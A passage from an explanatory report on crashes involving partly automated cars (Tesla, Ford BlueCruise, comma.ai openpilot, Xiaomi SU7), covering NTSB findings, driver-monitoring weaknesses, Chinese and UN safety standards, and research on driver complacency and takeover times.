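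The evidence supports partly blaming both McGee and Tesla. McGee sped and took his eyes off the road, while Tesla let a driver with his record keep using the system on a road it was not meant for. The exact split is a matter of judgement. The argument about design is much weaker for Katy so far, because nobody has published evidence that the Katy driver was inattentive or had misunderstood the system.

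### When a car should disobey

The Katy case raises the question of whether a car should ever override the accelerator. The Key Largo trial could mostly avoid this question because McGee pressed the pedal only lightly. A driver who floors the accelerator with a house straight ahead has almost certainly made a mistake or lost control, so the car could be designed to ignore the pedal in that situation.

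Some cars already override the accelerator at low speed. If their sensors detect an obstacle close ahead or behind and the driver pushes the accelerator suddenly and hard, the car cuts the power, and in some designs it also brakes. These safeguards mainly address accidents in car parks, where a driver who means to brake or reverse drives forward through a shop window.

UN Regulation No. 175 sets a standard for these safeguards, which it calls acceleration control for pedal error. In its test, the car stands still 1 metre or 1.5 metres from an obstacle, and the tester presses the accelerator all the way down. The car must avoid the obstacle or limit the speed of the collision. If it hits the obstacle, it must be going no more than 8 km/h and at least 30% slower than without the system. Japan will require the safeguard in new domestically built cars with automatic gearboxes from September 2028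 and in imported ones a year later. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations.

Another UN rule, Regulation No. 152 on automatic emergency braking in cars, lets drivers interrupt the braking by a deliberate action that shows they are aware of the emergency, and gives kickdown, a hard push on the accelerator, as an example. The same push that counts as a probable mistake in a car standing in front of a wall can therefore count as an informed decision in a moving car. Each interpretation is reasonable for the situation its rule was written for, but neither rule would necessarily have helped in Katy, where a driver floored the accelerator in a car that may already have been moving.

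Blocking the accelerator does little harm when the car is stopped in front of a wall. If the sensors have misidentified tall grass as an obstacle, the driver loses a few seconds. Blocking it is more dangerous at higher speeds. A driver who pulls out across a busy road and sees a lorry coming may need full power to get clear, and without it the car could stay in the lorry's path. Someone trapped between the barriers of a railway crossing may have to drive through one of them, but the sensors would detect only an obstacle.

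Tesla argued that cars that braked for objects outside their lane would also brake for hazards that did not exist, and could be hit from behind. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla's appeal, makes the same point and cites drivers' complaints about automatic brakes. This is a good argument against braking for every parked car at the roadside. It is a weaker argument against reacting to a vehicle directly in the car's path beyond the end of the road, provided that the software can tell the two situations apart. On the evidence at trial, production cars in 2019 could not make that distinction reliably enough to act on it.

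Unlike a refusal to accelerate, a loud alert when the car detected the end of the road would have left McGee in charge, and it might have made him look up. Tesla objects that false alarms teach drivers to ignore real ones, so the alert would have to be rare. It could sound only when the driver is holding down the accelerator, the road is about to end and the car is going too fast to make the turn. A warning might help less when someone has mistaken the accelerator for the brake, because that person already knows something is wrong and is responding by pushing harder.

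For that driver, the car could limit the command without rejecting it. If the Model 3 in Katy had been limited to 45 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit, it would have hit the house with about 60% less energy than at 73 mph. A driver rushing someone to hospital would lose very little time on such a street. But the car would have to identify the road correctly. If it mistook a motorway for the residential street beside it, it could hold the driver at 45 mph in traffic moving at 70. A second firm press could lift the limit, though a panicking driver might also press twice.

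## Watching a car that usually drives itself: the 2024 Ford BlueCruise crashes

In early 2024, two drivers of Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stopped vehicles at more than 70 mph. Unlike the drivers in Key Largo and Katy, who were pressing the accelerator when they crashed, these drivers touched neither pedal, and their cars did not brake. Both were using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in a mode that allows hands-free driving. The NTSB published its final report on the crashes in March 2026.

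BlueCruise combines adaptive cruise control with steering that keeps the car in the middle of its lane. The hands-free mode works only on mapped motorways, which Ford calls Blue Zones. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. If the driver looks away from the road for five straight seconds, the car displays a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver still doesn't look back, the warnings become more insistent, and eventually the car slows to about 6 mph or stops.

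### San Antonio, February 24

At 9:48 p.m., a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10, following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. He had bought the car new and driven it almost 12,000 miles. Ahead of him, a Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane. Investigators could not determine why, but the Honda driver's blood alcohol level was about four times Texas's legal limit.

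The road was straight and lit, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. An attentive driver could have seen the Honda from 1,300 feet away, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. A woman in a Chevrolet without cruise control reached the Honda first and moved quickly into the right-hand lane. She saw the crash in her mirror 5 to 15 seconds later, by her varying estimates. The Ford was therefore too far behind her for her car to have hidden the Honda until the last moment.

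The Ford warned its driver to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, he looked from the screen to the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and spent the other 4 seconds looking at the screen. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph and killed the Honda's driver. The Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

The computer that should have saved the Ford's sensor data recorded nothing, so nobody knows whether the car detected the Honda at all.

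### Philadelphia, March 3

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford through roadworks on Interstate 95, where the speed limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Hyundai Genesis travelling ahead of the Ford swerved around them, lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the drivers of both stopped cars, one of whom was standing beside the cars while the other was getting out.

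This time the car saved two seconds of sensor data. Two seconds before impact, its radar and camera were tracking a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead and well to the right, probably the Genesis leaving the lane. For about the next second, they detected no vehicle ahead. They detected the Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was 15 metres away, but with a confidence of 0, and emergency braking requires 5. The system requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds.

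With no vehicle in the way, the Elantra would have been visible for about 5 seconds at the Ford's speed and nearly 8 seconds at the speed limit. The Genesis blocked the view for part of that time, but the recording was too short to show for how long. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time to at least start avoiding the Elantra.

This driver was drunk. Investigators estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08, and a blood test also found cannabis. A photograph that the monitoring camera took two seconds before the crash shows her facing forward and holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. She told police that the car was in "auto drive" and going no faster than 64 mph.

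### What the cars would not brake for

Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is going faster than 65 mph. "Stationary" means that the sensors have never registered the vehicle as moving. Both cars were above that speed, so their cruise control would not have braked even if it had detected the stopped vehicles in time.

Ford chose this limit because, at long range, sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car. Like Tesla in the Key Largo case, it wanted to avoid false braking. The trade-off is defensible, but Ford left the limit out of the owner's manual, which warned only in general terms that cruise control is not a crash-avoidance system.

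A driver's experience could be even more misleading than the manual. The cruise control can follow the car in front to a stop because the sensors have tracked that car while it was moving. Below 65 mph, it can also brake for a car that was already stationary when the sensors first detected it. A driver who has seen many such stops might reasonably expect the car to stop for a Honda standing on the motorway. But that depends on a speed threshold and on what the sensors registered earlier, neither of which the driver can see.

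Automatic emergency braking, which should have been the backup, was switched on in both cars. According to the manual, it could detect stationary vehicles at any speed up to the car's maximum, though less reliably at night. But Ford told investigators that, at night and at motorway speed, it would not expect radar and camera systems of that generation to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to trigger braking. The main American tests of emergency braking at the time used speeds of up to 25 mph, and the European ones up to about 50 mph.

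Cruise control and emergency braking therefore had the same weakness, and in that situation only the driver could stop the car. The failure was silent because BlueCruise kept the car centred and at a steady speed, as it would have on an empty road.

Drivers could also switch off emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise until they next restarted the car. Neither driver had done so, but the NTSB objected to the option because it removes a layer of protection when the driver may be paying less attention. According to the news site ArcaMax, Ford says BlueCruise 1.4 and later work only with emergency braking on.

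New cars should do better in this situation from September 2029, when a US standard will require most of them to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, and at least to begin emergency braking at speeds up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph would hit the stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. According to crash research the NTSB cites, hitting at 39 mph instead of 74 mph lowers the risk of serious or fatal injury from 76% to less than 1%.

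### What the camera counted as attention

The five-second timer restarted whenever the camera detected the driver looking at the road, even for 0.2 seconds. The San Antonio driver looked at the screen for four of the last five seconds before the crash, yet the system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Over the last 30 seconds, which included the two earlier warnings, he looked away for 14 to 20 seconds.

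In Philadelphia, the system recorded that the driver had watched the road throughout the last five seconds. To test how that could happen, investigators seated a man in the same posture in another Mach-E, with a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When he looked at the phone, held upright or sideways, the system recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. The camera faces the driver from the steering column and cannot detect an object held above the wheel. When he looked at the top of the wheel without a phone, the system correctly recorded that his eyes were off the road.

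Better monitoring was technically possible. The table compares Ford's system with the October 2025 requirements of Euro NCAP, a European car safety rating programme, as the NTSB describes them.

| | Ford system in the crashes | Euro NCAP requirement |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | No warning | Detected at 10 seconds in total within 30 |
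| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated short looks |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

Under the European rules, the San Antonio driver would have exceeded the limit for repeated looks away, and none of his last three glances at the road would have reset the count. When a system treats a glance as proof of attention, drivers learn that a glance is enough. It is less certain that another warning would have saved the Honda's driver, because the Ford's driver had already received two in half a minute and soon went back to the screen each time.

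There is some evidence that drivers learn this. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy described a 2024 study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Drivers in the study learned the sequence of warnings and found gaps in which they could do other things. McGee's repeated strikeouts before the Key Largo crash fit the same pattern, although his car checked his hands, not his eyes.

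Camera monitoring is still clearly better than measuring the force of the driver's hands on the wheel. In the first fatal US crash of a partly automated car, at Williston, Florida, in 2016, the driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the wheel sensor detected his hands for a total of 25 seconds.

### Two modes and two speed limits

BlueCruise also has a hands-required mode, which works on most roads with clear lane markings. If a driver in hands-free mode accelerates past 80 mph, the car switches to hands-required mode. A driver who keeps their hands off the wheel after that is making a mode error. The steering assistance continues, so the driver has to notice a different icon on the display or a warning to know that the mode has changed.

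The San Antonio driver seems to have handled such changes well. His car switched from hands-free to hands-required mode twice earlier in the trip, each time with a visual alert, and he put a hand on the wheel within two seconds. The Philadelphia car changed state four times in 27 seconds, from standby to off, back to standby, then to hands-required mode and finally to hands-free mode. Its records don't show which changes the driver made and which the car made. Both cars were in hands-free mode when they crashed, so confusion between the two modes probably did not cause either crash.

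The modes' maximum speeds are harder to justify. Hands-required mode allowed cruising at up to 113 mph, far above any speed at which anyone had shown that emergency braking worked. Ford also offered a version of cruise control that adjusts to the posted speed limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it. It was almost certainly off in the Philadelphia crash, because the car was going faster than its settings allow. Even when it was on, drivers could set a speed up to 20 mph over the limit, which would have allowed 65 mph in those roadworks.

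According to ArcaMax, Ford replied that drivers cannot use BlueCruise above 80 mph and are always responsible for choosing a suitable speed. In the 2022 cars involved in these crashes, however, the limit applied only to hands-free mode. To choose a suitable speed, drivers also need to know how much worse the sensors perform at higher speeds, which Ford had not explained.

### Why people stop checking

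Two different things can go wrong when a person monitors a machine. Attention can fade because very little happens, or complacency can set in.

Norman Mackworth's clock test, the work behind Bainbridge's half-hour limit, measured how attention fades. For two hours, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second. Twelve times in each half hour, the pointer jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key when they noticed. Mackworth reported in 1948 that they missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

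This only partly explains the Ford crashes. The San Antonio driver had been driving for about 25 minutes, and the Philadelphia driver had switched to hands-free mode less than a minute and a half before she crashed. Both were probably looking at a screen, and neither had lost attention from staring at an empty road.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied something closer to the drivers' situation in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'*. Volunteers at a simple flight simulator kept a marker on target and managed the fuel by hand, while a computer monitored the engine gauges and handled most of the faults. The volunteers had to catch the faults it missed. The computer's reliability stayed constant for one group, at either about 56% or about 87%, and alternated between those two levels every ten minutes for the other.

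Volunteers whose computer had constant reliability caught about 33% of the faults it missed, compared with about 82% for those whose computer varied in reliability. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes. In a second experiment, volunteers had only the gauges to watch, and they detected the missed faults well whether or not the reliability changed.

The second experiment suggests that people can supervise a machine for a while when they have nothing else to do, but do it less well when another task competes for their attention. That task could be using a navigation screen or a phone.

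The experiment's percentages do not apply directly to driving. A stopped car is easier to see than a change on a gauge, and missing it has much worse consequences, so drivers may watch more carefully than the volunteers did. But even at its best, the computer in the experiment missed one fault in eight, which regularly reminded the volunteers that it was fallible, whereas a driver may use BlueCruise for months without such a reminder.

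People are also more likely to miss hazards when hazards are rare. The NTSB cites an experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, they missed obvious hazards 57% of the time. In a related study, half the clips contained a hazard, and younger people needed to see the road for about a quarter of a second to detect 80% correctly. Older people needed just under half a second. The San Antonio driver's longest look at the road in his last five seconds was 0.4 seconds, on a quiet motorway where he had little reason to expect a stopped car.

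People may notice problems less reliably when they supervise a task than when they do it themselves. Homendy described a 2001 study in which air traffic controllers were worse at spotting aircraft on conflicting courses when they only monitored the traffic than when they controlled it, especially when traffic was heavy. She avoids the lane-centring system in her own Subaru because she knows she would get distracted, though she does use adaptive cruise control.

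Manual drivers get distracted too. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, also cited by the NTSB, people steering for themselves took an average of 2 seconds to react to a hazard after looking inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds, and they crashed more often. After looks of less than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds and had no collisions. Automation lets drivers look away for longer before they have to look up. A manual driver who looked at a screen for half of every minute at 75 mph would soon drift towards the next lane and have to look up. BlueCruise kept the Ford in the middle of its lane, so nothing forced its driver to look up.

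People check reliable machines, such as lifts and smoke alarms, less often than unreliable ones. This is usually sensible, though calling it complacency can make it sound like a character flaw. It becomes dangerous when the machine's rare failures are silent and leave only seconds to respond, so the time a driver needs to take over matters a great deal.

### Causes, recommendations and Ford's reply

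The NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the Ford driver's failure to respond, because relying too much on BlueCruise had left the driver distracted. The Ford's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed to the crash, as did the Honda's position in the road, which may have resulted from its driver being drunk.

In the Philadelphia crash, it blamed the driver's impairment by alcohol (possibly worsened by cannabis), her distraction (probably by a phone), and her overreliance on the system. Her speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting system properly with BlueCruise also contributed.

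The San Antonio crash is stronger evidence against the automation than the Philadelphia crash. The San Antonio driver showed no signs of intoxication, knew his car well and had plenty of time to see the hazard. The Philadelphia driver was so drunk that she might have crashed in any car, and investigators never interviewed her and did not know how often she had used BlueCruise.

The NTSB recommended that Ford change the driver monitoring in new cars to add up repeated glances away from the road, tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, and warn drivers sooner. It also asked Ford to require emergency braking whenever BlueCruise is on and to allow less speeding. It asked NHTSA to require all new Level 2 cars to have similar monitoring, record what the automation was doing, and notify the manufacturer after a serious crash.

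The investigators made the last request because of their own difficulties. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the investigators. Such gaps also distort the national figures. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving Level 2 systems and Ford reported 35, but Tesla's cars usually send crash data to the company automatically, so the totals cannot show which company's system is safer.

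In letters dated April 14, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford and the regulators to respond within 90 days. Ford had already told the car site CarPro that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", that alcohol was a key factor in the crashes, and that it would seriously consider the recommendations. According to ArcaMax, Ford had also said investigators had not found that the functioning of emergency braking or its speed-limiting cruise control was a factor in either crash.

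The absence of equipment failures is a weak defence, as it was for the Fiat Chrysler lever. Ford's point about alcohol is true of the Philadelphia driver, but in San Antonio the drunk driver was in the stopped car. Ford's last point is hard to reconcile with the official findings, which list among the contributing causes that emergency braking failed to detect the Honda and that the speed-limiting system was poorly integrated.

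Software updates may not be enough to prevent such crashes. The board concluded that both would still have happened with a newer version of BlueCruise, according to CBT News, a trade outlet for car dealers. CBT News also reported that NHTSA has been running its own investigation of the system, which it upgraded to a more detailed engineering analysis in January 2025.

### Stopped vehicles again: openpilot

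In September 2026, NHTSA began investigating a similar pattern of crashes in cars with an aftermarket driver-assistance system. Comma.ai sells a device that owners attach to the windscreen and plug into the car's electronics. Its openpilot software, which anyone can copy and modify, steers the car. According to the Chinese trade article *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (汽车商业评论, 2026), openpilot also controls the speed in some models, while in others the car's original cruise control handles speed and braking.

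Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that the investigation covers about 30,000 devices and five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles in the same lane. Two of the crashes killed a total of three people, and four injured another 11. NHTSA's early review suggests that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" the vehicles ahead.

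One of the fatal crashes appears to have happened in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, in February 2026. According to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, a Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on. Two people in the back of the Toyota died.

Comma.ai, like Ford, uses a camera to check whether the driver is attentive. Unlike Ford, it disclosed the main weakness. Its website lists stationary vehicles in the same lane among the things that can affect openpilot's cruise control. It also tells drivers to stay ready to take over at all times. But NHTSA noted that the company advertises hands-free driving and software that can drive "for hours without intervention". A buyer whose car does drive for hours without intervention has less and less reason to remember the warning.

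It is too early to call these crashes a repeat of San Antonio. NHTSA has confirmed that the system was on or engaged in several of them, but a device can be on without controlling the car, and nobody has published data on where the drivers were looking. The Toyota in Louisiana was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by outside developers. If openpilot's code contributed to that crash, investigators will have to work out whether the fault lay in comma.ai's original software, the changes to it, or how either worked with Toyota's own systems.

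## Taking over within seconds: the 2025 Xiaomi crash and takeover experiments

Neither Ford driver braked or steered before impact. In March 2025, a driver in eastern China braked and steered about a second after the car's warning but still hit a concrete barrier at almost 100 km/h.

### The Xiaomi crash

On the night of March 29, three university students were travelling through Anhui province in a Xiaomi SU7, an electric saloon. The car was doing 116 km/h in Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), a Level 2 mode for motorways. Shen's *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three* cites the company's statement that roadworks had closed part of the expressway and diverted traffic to the opposite side. Fortune (2025) reported that NOA had been on for less than 20 minutes, and that the car had issued alerts because the driver apparently wasn't holding the wheel.

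Xiaomi published a log of the last seconds, which Carscoops reproduces:

| Time | Car | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 10:44:24 p.m. | Warns of an obstacle ahead and starts braking | No input reported |
| 10:44:25 | Under the driver's control | Steers 22 degrees left and brakes at 31% |
| 10:44:26 | Under the driver's control | Steers 1 degree right and brakes at 38% |
| Shortly afterwards | Hits a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h | |

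The car caught fire, and all three students died.

At 116 km/h a car covers 32 metres every second and needs roughly 65 metres to stop, even with hard braking on a dry road. A driver who takes one second to reach the brake therefore needs about 100 metres to stop after the warning. The log doesn't include the distance to the barrier, but the car still had about 70% of its kinetic energy when it hit.

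The driver reacted quickly but, as far as the log shows, never braked fully. Somebody who had been watching the lane closure approach might have braked harder or earlier, or steered towards the gap in the barriers. Taking over may also have weakened the braking, because the car had started to slow down by itself and the driver's 31% braking replaced whatever it would have done next. This is a guess, since nobody has published how hard the car was braking or was about to brake. If it happened, the failure depended on shared control, because a driver without automation would have had no automatic braking to override.

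All these figures come from Xiaomi, the car's manufacturer. Xiaomi gave its data to the police on March 31, but Gizmochina's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Kills Three* (2025) reports that the company had not yet had access to the car. The same article suggests that NOA's difficulty in detecting small obstacles such as traffic cones may have contributed to the crash.

The closest thing to an official finding is a recall that China's market regulator announced on September 19, 2025. Xiaomi would update the software of 116,887 SU7s, nearly a third of those it had delivered, according to Yicai Global's *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks*. According to the notice, which Taibo's *Partial vehicles with L2 assisted driving pose safety hazards* quotes, some cars with NOA on might not adequately recognise, warn of or handle "extreme special scenarios", which could lead to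 a collision if the driver did not step in promptly.

The notice describes a weakness in the car model, not the cause of one crash. If the phrase covers lane closures, it is an odd choice, because roadworks are common on motorways. The notice also relies on drivers intervening promptly, but the driver in the Anhui crash began to intervene within about a second.

### What China now requires

In April 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told carmakers to test driver assistance rigorously and to avoid exaggerated marketing, according to a timeline in Caixin's *Xiaomi Recalls 117,000 SU7 EVs in China Over Driver Assistance Safety Risks* (2025). In September the ministry published a draft of a compulsory safety standard for Level 2 systems. The final version, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

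The ministry began developing the standard in 2024, before the crash, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026). The crash probably added urgency. The market was also growing fast. By 2026, 70% of new passenger cars in China had Level 2 systems, and more than 30% had a navigation-guided mode like the one in the SU7.

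The standard sets requirements for single-lane, multi-lane and navigation-guided systems. Regulators will assess these systems through track tests, road trials and a review of the maker's documents. Besides system performance, the standard covers data recording, the driver interface, user instructions and user training, according to Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026). The training rule addresses Bainbridge's point about highly reliable automation.

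The ministry also wanted to prevent misuse, and China Daily (2026) reported that its April 2026 draft required drivers to stay actively engaged. According to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, the draft allowed a car to temporarily lock drivers out of the assistance system if they repeatedly took their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. Such a lockout would have affected McGee, who restarted Autopilot minutes after each strikeout.

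A separate standard will require automatic emergency braking in light vehicles from January 2028, according to SESEC's *First Mandatory Standard for Automotive Driver Assistance Systems in China*. Such braking could help more than any alert when only two seconds remain, provided it responds to roadwork barriers as well as cars.

*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, describes a year-long enforcement campaign that four agencies began in August 2026. Inspectors are checking whether carmakers have tested their driver-assistance systems adequately, advertised them honestly, considered foreseeable misuse and kept the logs that crash investigators need. In September the Supreme People's Court advised judges that they may order companies to hand over complete driver-assistance records when the cause of a crash is disputed. Families would then depend less on a log that the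 manufacturer chose to publish.

### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a car approaching a lane closure at night sounds an alarm. The driver must notice the alarm, look up at the road, and understand that the lane ends, that the barrier is solid and that the open lane is on the left. The driver then decides whether to brake, steer or do both, and acts. Finally, the driver must stabilise the car, because a sharp swerve at motorway speed needs a well-judged correction in the other direction.

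These steps can overlap. A driver may sensibly start braking while still working out where the open lane is, because slowing down gives them more time. A driver who was already watching the road can skip the first two steps and may have finished the third before the alarm sounds.

A hand on the wheel marks the start of the fifth step, but a driver can grab the wheel without completing the earlier ones. An alarm is startling, and months of warnings about loose hands may have taught the driver to grab the wheel whenever the car beeps. The driver then grips it before having any idea what is ahead. A car that treats a firm grip as the end of the takeover may switch off its steering before the driver has decided what to do.

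Earlier research that Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* found that having hands on the wheel and eyes on the road is only weakly related to a safe takeover. The paper also describes an attempt to predict, from several physiological and contextual measures, whether a driver's control in the first three seconds would be good or bad. The prediction scored only 64% on a scale that penalises both misses and false alarms.

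Sun and colleagues built a computer model of a driver who misjudges distances, gives extra weight to objects that approach quickly, and acts after a delay. As a real driver takes over, the software adjusts these human limits to match the driver's movements and predicts where the car is heading. In a test with 41 people, the adjustable model identified more of the hazardous takeovers, and did so earlier, than versions with fixed limits.

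Their aim is for the car to correct a driver's unsafe first movements. That could help a driver who swerves too far, but it creates a new problem of arbitration, because the car would have to override the driver seconds after its own software had failed, possibly because that software had misread the same scene.

### How long takeovers take

Most researchers study takeovers in simulators, where they time how long drivers take to respond when the car asks them to take over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, highlight two results. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and measured how takeover time varies with the time available, the driver's other activities, the type of alert and the urgency of the situation. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when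 there was no emergency. At the Xiaomi's speed, the car would travel about 60 metres in the shortest of those times and more than 800 metres in the longest.

Eriksson and Stanton argued that researchers should report the full spread of takeover times, because a few drivers take far longer than the rest. These drivers can be missed if only the average is reported. If ten drivers each need 5 seconds, and in another group of ten, nine need 4 seconds and one needs 14, both groups average 5 seconds. With 8 seconds' notice from the car, everyone in the first group takes over in time, but one driver in the second group does not. Making the nine quick drivers faster would lower the average without helping the tenth.

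Nothing forced these drivers to hurry, and some may have finished what they were doing or checked the mirrors first, so the figure of 25.7 seconds doesn't mean that a driver would wait that long in front of a barrier. Urgency shortens the response, but a faster takeover isn't always safer, since the driver may have saved time by not looking around.

A 2019 review by McDonald and colleagues concluded that people respond to takeovers much as they respond to emergencies in manual driving. In the most promising models, drivers brake once they have gathered enough evidence of danger, such as the growing image of the car ahead, rather than after a fixed delay. A driver who looks up late starts gathering that evidence late, which would explain some of the slowest responses.

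The type of hazard also affects how drivers take over. In a simulator study by Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), *When Context Dominates*, drivers took over for either a pedestrian or a crash scene on the road. The pedestrian led to longer and more variable manoeuvres, perhaps because a person on foot can stop, run or turn back. Having a conversation or doing a memory task affected how drivers handled the car less than the type of hazard did. This doesn't show that using a phone is safe, because both tasks let drivers keep their eyes on the road.

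Takeover times measured in simulators apply best to Level 3 cars, which have to request a takeover. A Level 2 driver may get no request. The takeover time then starts when the hazard becomes visible, and it includes the time before the driver realizes they need to take over.

### 16,446 takeovers on real roads

Wang and Zhou's ADAS-TO dataset contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. The recordings come from devices running software based on openpilot. In about two-thirds of the clips, this software only recorded what the car's factory system did, and in the rest it did the driving itself. Each clip covers the ten seconds before the system disengaged and the ten seconds after.

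Many takeovers are routine, such as braking for a red light that the system cannot handle. Wang and Zhou therefore focused on 6,206 cases in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another vehicle, with no turn, lane change or stop at a junction coming up.

In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged. The median gap was only 0.08 seconds, and pressing the brake normally switches the system off, so this order doesn't necessarily reflect foresight. The finding mainly shows that both controllers are briefly active at the same time, and that investigators can't determine exactly when the driver began to act from a record of when the system disengaged.

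The more important result concerns time-to-collision, the time left before two vehicles touch if neither changes speed. It equals the gap between them divided by how fast the gap is closing. A car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) that is 30 metres behind a lorry doing 15 metres per second closes the gap at 10 metres per second, so its time-to-collision is 3 seconds.

Suppose the driver takes a second to react and then brakes moderately, at 3 metres per second squared, while the lorry keeps its speed:

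| Seconds since the start | Closing speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Time-to-collision (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 3.0 |
| 1, braking begins | 10 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 7 | 11.5 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The car ends up about 3 metres behind the lorry without hitting it, but time-to-collision keeps falling for more than a second after the driver starts to brake. With the lorry's speed constant, time-to-collision rises only when the braking exceeds the closing speed squared divided by the gap. When the driver first brakes, the closing speed is 10 metres per second and the gap is 20 metres, so the braking would have to exceed 10² ÷ 20, or 5 metres per second squared. The driver is braking at only 3.

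Wang and Zhou found this pattern on real roads. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, time-to-collision fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than it had at any point in the five seconds before. Among takeovers with braking, the average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. They estimate that about a quarter of the closing conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds.

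These figures show that a car can be in more danger just after the driver takes over than just before, so a system should keep assessing the risk of collision after the driver touches the brake. They do not show that the drivers made things worse, because Wang and Zhou had selected cases in which the gap was already shrinking, and as the table shows, even a successful response can take a while to reverse that. The recordings also cannot show what the system would have done if the driver had left it on.

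Most of the takeovers were not close calls. In the filtered cases where the gap to a vehicle ahead was closing, the median minimum time-to-collision was 12.8 seconds before the system disengaged and 8.7 seconds after. Wang and Zhou separately reviewed 749 of the more alarming events and labelled 323 of them as a rapid approach to a vehicle in the car's path. In 40% of these, time-to-collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover. In about 30%, the vehicle visible on video was missing from the car's logged data, appeared there late or did not match it. The Ford in the Philadelphia crash had a similar problem.

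Drivers also seem to notice when a system brakes later than they would. Wang and Zhou fitted a model to how drivers braked after taking over, then compared it with how the systems had approached other vehicles. They measured each approach by the inverse of time-to-collision, which grows as a collision gets nearer. When this measure exceeded the model's value by 0.01 per second, roughly the difference between 10 and 9 seconds to a collision, the odds that the driver would take over in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher. The effect is modest, and including it improved predictions only slightly.

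This is evidence that supervision often works. But a collection of takeovers includes only cases in which the system disengaged, usually because the driver did something, so it provides little evidence about drivers like the one in San Antonio, who never reacted. The drivers in it are also unusual, since many chose to install a recording device and share their drives.

### When the car gives no warning

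Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested silent failures directly. They put 48 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself around a city and gave no alarm when it failed to respond to six hazards, including a pedestrian stepping out from behind an advertising board and a parked car pulling out. The hazard, or a clue to it such as the board, was visible 8 to 15 seconds ahead.

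Drivers did not take over in 32 of the 218 events in the analysis, or about one in seven. The drivers who did take over acted, on average, 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. At 50 km/h a car travels about 15 metres in that time and needs roughly 12 metres to stop under hard braking, so many of these takeovers would have left almost no margin.

Even this result may overstate how well the drivers performed. The researchers counted a takeover as successful once the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake more than 10% of the way. The Xiaomi driver's takeover would have met this standard. The simulator then skipped the rest of the event, so drivers didn't have to choose the right direction, avoid the pedestrian or stabilise the car.

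The drivers had also practised a silent failure beforehand and then faced another every few minutes, so they had more reason to expect one than drivers on real roads do. However, they knew that nobody could get hurt.

Drivers had about 0.6 seconds less to spare at night than by day, and about a second less when the hazard was hidden at first. They were also less likely to take over at all in both situations.

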